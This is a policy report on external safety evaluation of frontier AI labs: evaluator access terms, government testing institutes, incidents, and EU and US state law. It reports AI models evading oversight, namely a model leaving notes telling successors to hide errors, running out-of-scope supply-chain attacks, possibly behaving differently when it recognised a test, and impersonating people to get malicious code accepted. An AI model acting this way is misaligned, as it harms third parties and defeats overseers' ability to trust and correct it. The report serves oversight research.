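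Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a harder case. In September Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with work that includes testing models, attacking them as an adversary would, and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also sells services built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through a joint business group announced in December 2025. The Forum's letter would allow Anthropic to pay for the evaluation but would exclude an evaluator that has other significant business with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own looser criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still have a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

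### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI calls them "assessors". The announcement includes general protocols on matters such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication, but the scope and access differ a lot between organisations.

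Apollo's concern about subversion is not purely hypothetical. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions that advised them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
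2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. Anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. One clear attempt at subversion inside the company would refute the third claim, but months without one could mean either that the models are safe or that Apollo was looking in the wrong logs. How much a favourable report is worth therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's access.

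Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning with the available reasoning traces, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. It can also send questions to checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training. But it works on OpenAI's machines, and its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information makes the company look bad.

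METR has the most freedom but the narrowest scope. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, it would set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and transcripts, and repeat its searches as it learned more. In a footnote quoted by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also wanted access to the codebase and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

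Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, so its pilot is the closest of the four to checking how a developer evaluates itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read their raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly). OpenAI will give them many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

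Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, the public could learn of it only from OpenAI or from an assessment after release. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results inform release decisions.

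Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for them, though it will also publish some. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and it does seem closer to a technical service than to an assessment for the public. Goodfire's help may still make models safer.

The following table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access to systems and people | Control over publication | What the evaluator can do about a refusal |
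|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and records; employees whom OpenAI has authorised | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain publicly how redactions and missing access affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misalignment in one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's usual practice |
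| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | List refused requests publicly; appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's usual practice |
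| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices; six people | Roughly that of internal risk assessment teams, with exceptions | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | Challenge redactions publicly |

Transluce has the clearest route of appeal. It takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI still decides whether to grant a request for more access. Transluce can probably put the most pressure on OpenAI through its right to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusal affected its conclusions.

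### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest candidates, and the parties must keep a record of formal conversations. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, Boise State Public Radio reports.

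Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that her team changed how it rewarded a model because the model had started to hide its mistakes. To publish this, Apollo needs either independent proof, for example from the training records, or an attestation from OpenAI, which is a formal statement that the information is correct. If Apollo finds no proof and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo has to leave the information out, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

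Under this rule, the company attests to what its own employee told an outsider, which is the reverse of a witnessed test, where an outsider attests to the company's account. There are decent reasons for the rule, since an engineer can be wrong or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But the rule also lets OpenAI veto testimony that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere, and interviews are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down.

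The procedure may also discourage employees from speaking. To request an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and with a short list of authorised people, OpenAI could often guess who had said it. Employees could still discuss minor technical matters fairly easily, but an engineer who thinks her manager is ignoring a serious problem would need more courage to speak.

### The October dismissals

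Employees had recent reason to be cautious, because in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also been involved in it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI's stated reason, as thezvi summarises it, was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni reject this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak says that internal policies were still developing during an unprecedented investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says that board members and senior executives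 knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's explanation suggests a different complaint. She says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, accidentally opened a sensitive message after IT failed to remove it, and reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking material to The Information, a technology news outlet that had published a story on supposed new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

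An outsider can't tell from this who is right. The letter is detailed, but its writers have an obvious interest in the dispute, and a company has legitimate reasons to punish real breaches of confidentiality. The effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. Korbak and the letter's other writers say their colleagues are now guessing what is allowed, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Embedded evaluators need people like Korbak, who know which records exist and will say when a set looks incomplete. If employees think they could lose their jobs for helping too much, evaluators will get less help even when the contract allows it.

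The three also urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from Altman's pledge. When the four agreements appeared a month later, the three thought OpenAI had done so.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is not comparable to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, a critic outside the programme, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni, quoted by thezvi, said outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public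 commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the authorised list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

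The point about standards is only partly right. No binding standard exists, but OpenAI could have adopted AEF-1, the Forum's conditions or METR's October proposal. Even without a standard, it is clear that a person without Slack access, who may discuss company matters only with listed colleagues, is not much like an employee. OpenAI's better argument is that these are first pilots. A company that has never hosted outsiders for months at a time may reasonably start by giving them less access, and Transluce's planned follow-up is some evidence that access will grow. OpenAI has also linked the programme to the White House Accord, which called for independent assessment without explaining how to do it. The four agreements probably meet that commitment, which is considerably weaker than Altman's.

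In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, complained publicly, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026). Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

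The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because the largest run in OpenAI's history is still only the reinforcement learning part of one model's training. Neither man has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so the exact limit remains unclear. But the access Chen describes is much more useful for checking some of Apollo's four claims than others. Records of a training run can show a good deal about whether training rewarded subversion, but they can't establish that models never attempted it while working inside the company, because that evidence is in the logs of internal use. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

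Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in late September, argues that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before anyone would have tested a finished model. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted much less access and called it an ambitious first step. It may have judged that some access was better than none, which is defensible as long as it can say publicly what it cannot see. Meinke's post suggests that the right to do so has some force, though Chen's irritation suggests that using it has drawbacks.

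### How the terms compare with the yardsticks

METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the Forum's condition. The comparison with internal risk assessment teams is almost the same as the letter's, and the letter allows an exception for protecting customer data. Withholding model architecture goes beyond that exception. OpenAI's pilots are all further from meeting the condition, mainly because OpenAI chooses the models, records and people in advance.

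OpenAI does better than Anthropic on variety. It admitted four organisations at once with different methods, while Anthropic has one evaluator with deep access and others at an early stage. OpenAI's pilots also allow reasonable time. Transluce has six weeks, or about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, compared with AEF-1's 20, and Apollo has about four months.

The letter's signatories would allow redaction only to protect critical interests, but OpenAI has wider rights. It can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and the ban on results from internal-only models covers even results that are not sensitive. Transluce can, however, communicate directly with a board committee, as the signatories ask.

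The largest gap may be in what evaluators examine. The signatories want them to examine a company's training, oversight and safeguard practices as well as its models. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, though that check is arguably an auditor's main job. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices.

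Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about conflicts of interest in AI evaluation, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The question misses someone who has just left the company or is discussing a job there. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier years too, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

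He cites an evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, though the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was correctly "No". His source is METR's own disclosures page, so METR told readers more than the question required. He also cites a researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the researcher's former job.

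Another objection is that an evaluator may have ties to a competitor of the company it evaluates. AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. OpenAI also has an interest in Goodfire. It reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire is said to have turned down. These ties leave Goodfire far from neutral between the two competitors, although its findings are mainly for OpenAI's engineers, who have their own reasons to notice if the work is poor.

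Bak-Coleman also thinks that AEF-1 doesn't adequately cover evaluators' personal ties or their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it can't address companies' use of future access to pressure evaluators. The disclosure gaps look easy to fix by copying the rules of medical journals. A strict ban on recent employment would have a greater drawback, since many of the people who understand these systems were trained at the labs.

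Future access is the hardest of these problems, because a company can invite a different evaluator next time without breaking any contract. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Forum's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and funding, but a promise not to sue does little for an evaluator that needs to be invited back. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term of several years, or having a body other than the company choose them, would help more.

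Judged against the AI Assurance Levels, all of these arrangements require the evaluators to trust the company a good deal. OpenAI selects almost everything its outside evaluators see. METR can find more for itself at Anthropic, which should make a misleading selection harder to maintain, but six people can't rule out deception by a company that controls the systems they search.

### Google, Meta and xAI

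Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also endorsed outside evaluators in September, in posts the AI Evaluator Forum cites with those of Amodei and Altman. Google, Meta and xAI later signed the White House Accord. None of these three companies seems to have published terms comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so there is little yet to measure against the yardsticks.

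They could copy an earlier, less demanding exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the developers used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic and the evaluators were still arguing over a much similar right in October.

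## Government institutes as testers in Britain and the United States

Because taxpayers fund them, government testers have fewer reasons than private evaluators such as METR and Apollo to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both run their own tests on models that companies have not yet released, so they are evaluators rather than witnesses to the companies' tests.

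### Legal basis and agreements

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its job as building evidence about the most advanced AI to inform policy. Parliament has not given AISI legal power over AI companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft work with it voluntarily.

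CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It also began in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, though its main work stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. CAISI had renegotiated the older two by then.

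According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and the tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

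CAISI had no permanent legal standing at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed. A commerce secretary could presumably redirect or close the centre as easily as rename it. Neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release, whereas the European Commission has legal powers over developers.

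### Where the two institutes stand in late 2026

Between February and October 2026, AISI published several dozen posts on its research and partnerships, including some work on developers' own safety measures. In July, for example, it described how its red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) was testing AI companies' internal monitors. This resembles the monitor trial described earlier, except that outsiders make the attacks.

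CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

It has no permanent leader either. In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days as director. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

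Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect closer ties with the president to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

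CAISSI has still produced some work, including advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the centre and published in October. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models. Even when the models recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it. This research is useful, but it does not replace a public report on whether a particular new model is safe.

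### Two rounds with Claude Mythos Preview

Many of AISI's hacking tests use "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. For a range called The Last Ones, AISI built a fictional corporate network and divided the attack into 32 steps. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

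The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good, a random split of the nine successes between them would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence, because the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and the earlier version had never completed it.

AISI set the test, scored it and published the results under its own name. Its choices affected the results, as a developer's would have. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

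AISI did not publish a pass mark, and Anthropic did not need its approval to release the model. AISI calls the first round pre-deployment testing, but it published its account only after Anthropic announced the model. The second round shows how quickly a result can go out of date, since anyone who relied on the April result would have underestimated a model that still had the same name in May.

### Conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra

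In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks outside its task during a simulation. AISI ran the test before the model's public release on 3 September and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The rate was 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

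The wording of the test may have contributed to the attacks. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets elsewhere. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

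OpenAI's tests had ranked the models the other way round. OpenAI reported at launch that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Both results could be correct because the tests were different. A witness at OpenAI's test could have truthfully confirmed the 0% result, but the public would still have needed AISI's test to learn that Astra behaved worse than Sol under other conditions. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

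AISI designed and scored its test, but OpenAI told the public about the behaviour first. Socket reports that OpenAI's system card described independent evaluations in which Astra attempted such attacks, while the launch announcement left them out. AISI published its own report 25 days after the release.

OpenAI also kept control of the release. Two days beforehand, it judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own rules, which require stronger safeguards before a release. AISI's findings may have influenced those safeguards, but AISI could not decide whether they were good enough. Of the five tasks involved in grading one's own work, AISI took over three for one test (setting, running and scoring it), shared publication with OpenAI, and left the company to decide what to do.

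### Advantages of a government tester

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, shows what a government can contribute. It is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its defences. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

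A private evaluator with enough money could perhaps build a similar range, but it would find it much harder to get an intelligence agency's help or a head of government's attention. AISI's findings reached the prime minister before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC used the findings to urge British organisations to reassess their security, while cautioning that they did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI again published after the model went on sale, this time about two weeks later, although OpenAI says AISI had tested a pre-release version.

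Irregular, a private company that tests models for hacking ability, had reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), writing that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and an error in AISI's range setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single outside tester, public or private.

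Security clearance probably matters most for weapons. A chemist without clearance, or a developer's staff, may not know which detail in a model's answer would help a weapons programme. CAISI can bring in government experts who do know. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have a unique ability to use classified information when they assess risks to national security. But outsiders can't check a classified test, so the public has to trust the government's summary, much as it had to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

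AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they don't need a developer's business, unlike a consulting firm that also sells the developer's products. But they do need access to its models. AISI can switch off a model's filters because developers treat it as a trusted partner. A developer annoyed by a harsh report could send its next model late or not at all, which gives even a state tester some reason to be tactful. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had tested 22 models without naming them and published only two detailed evaluations. It has since published more about named models, including some unflattering results.

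### Political pressure

CAISI's recent history shows the risk of relying on a single government tester. Burns had worked at AI labs, as have many people with the necessary expertise. He had sold or surrendered his stake, so a rule against current financial ties would still have allowed him to serve. If past employment at an out-of-favour company is enough to remove a director, the centre will have trouble finding another with comparable experience.

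The American government is also in open conflict with one of the companies it tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. CAISI kept its agreement with Anthropic, but if the centre published a damaging report on an Anthropic model, readers could reasonably wonder whether politics had influenced it, even if the tests were sound.

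Britain's AISI has had no comparable upheaval, but it too is part of a government that wants good relations with AI companies. Joint work offers some protection, because it is harder for one government to alter a finding that another helped produce. AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026, and both countries belong to an international network of such institutes.

### When the test causes the harm

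Outside testers can endanger people who have nothing to do with the test. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents run by AISI in a hacking exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.

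The actions occurred in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. This rate of about a fifth can't be generalized to all such tests, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but some agents went outside that scope even with correct instructions.

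On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran.

Tests run by private contractors have gone wrong too. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations involving Irregular. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. AISI had opened its connection deliberately, so a closer review of that decision could have prevented its incident. In the Anthropic case, someone needed to check that the environment was closed. A hold point would be a good way to require that check, because no hacking test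 could start until a person outside the team had confirmed the isolation.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It also announced finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It began searching past evaluations for similar behaviour and said it planned an independent review by METR, though the two were still discussing the scope. In October it reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

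Irregular faced less outside pressure. Neither Britain nor the United States licenses AI testers, so developers decide whether to use a contractor again after an accident. Irregular published its assessment of OpenAI's newest model in September.

AISI ran the December test of Zero Energy without internet access, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This protected outsiders, but the test still had the setup error. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI itself disclosed the mistake and plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

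## Laws and accords that call for outside assessment

AISI and CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission can require access, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither the EU nor Illinois requires a developer to let outsiders watch its own safety tests, although the Illinois law could make a voluntary promise to do so enforceable.

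### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, when a company's documents and answers don't settle whether it complies with the Act. The Commission may also evaluate models to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, and a warning from its panel of scientific advisers can prompt such an investigation. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

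The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and it sets the deadline. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. OpenAI's pilots offer no comparable protection. Apollo works on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could in principle track what Apollo looks at.

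The Commission can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. A company may object to an expert but doesn't choose one. To judge independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It could still appoint an expert who has had such contracts. If it applied the rule strictly, it would exclude many of the people with relevant experience, since METR, Apollo and Transluce all made agreements with developers in 2026.

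Experts must keep what they see confidential, so the public would depend on the Commission to learn what they found. The company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

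In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the company appears to have broken the Act. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a hold point, where a release must wait for a signature. In the EU, a release still goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for more routine outside testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer may skip the outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when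 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for safe models makes sense for small updates, but it is somewhat circular, since a developer may have only its own tests to show that the new model is as safe as the old one. The conflicting results from OpenAI and AISI on GPT-6 Astra illustrate the risk of relying on a developer's own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Commission's powers under the Act still apply to Meta.

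### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay will give developers time to prepare.

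The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's transparency rules and with its own "frontier AI framework", a public document explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. Because the company writes the framework, it still decides what it claims and what counts as meeting that claim. A developer that makes vague commitments will find the audit easier than one that makes exact ones. However, a company can't quietly weaken its framework, because it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

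The Act could also make voluntary promises more reliable. If a lab writes into its framework that an outsider will witness every trial of its internal monitor, it has a legal duty to keep that promise, and the auditor must check each year whether it did.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read this material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. It may pay them, but not according to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI. It is less clear whether Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, could audit Anthropic, because the Act's definitions don't cover what counts as a financial interest.

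The lead auditor signs a report that describes the audit's methods, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy. It may make the cuts needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Under the audit provisions, even the state's attorney general receives only the redacted copy. Anthropic could therefore have used the trade-secret exception to justify many of the cuts it made to METR's report on research acceleration.

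Under the Illinois Act, a bad audit does not stop a model's release. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. So in Illinois, the threat of publicity may matter more than the penalty.

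The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An auditor's report could help show that a company made such a statement. But the exception would probably protect a claim like the one Anthropic made in August, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because the company's private central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2.

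### California and New York

The Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates pushed for an audit requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law includes one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

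In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills, both on the supply of outside assessors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved assessors, "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must take steps to select and regulate them, with advice from working groups on standards. Each organisation will later report annually to the agency and the legislature. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

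An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to take part. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models, and a developer sued over an injury caused by a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This provision could have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier, since even a poorly earned certificate would have helped them in court. Legislators dropped it, so the law gives developers little reason to hire an approved organisation unless they need an auditor for Illinois or want to reassure customers.

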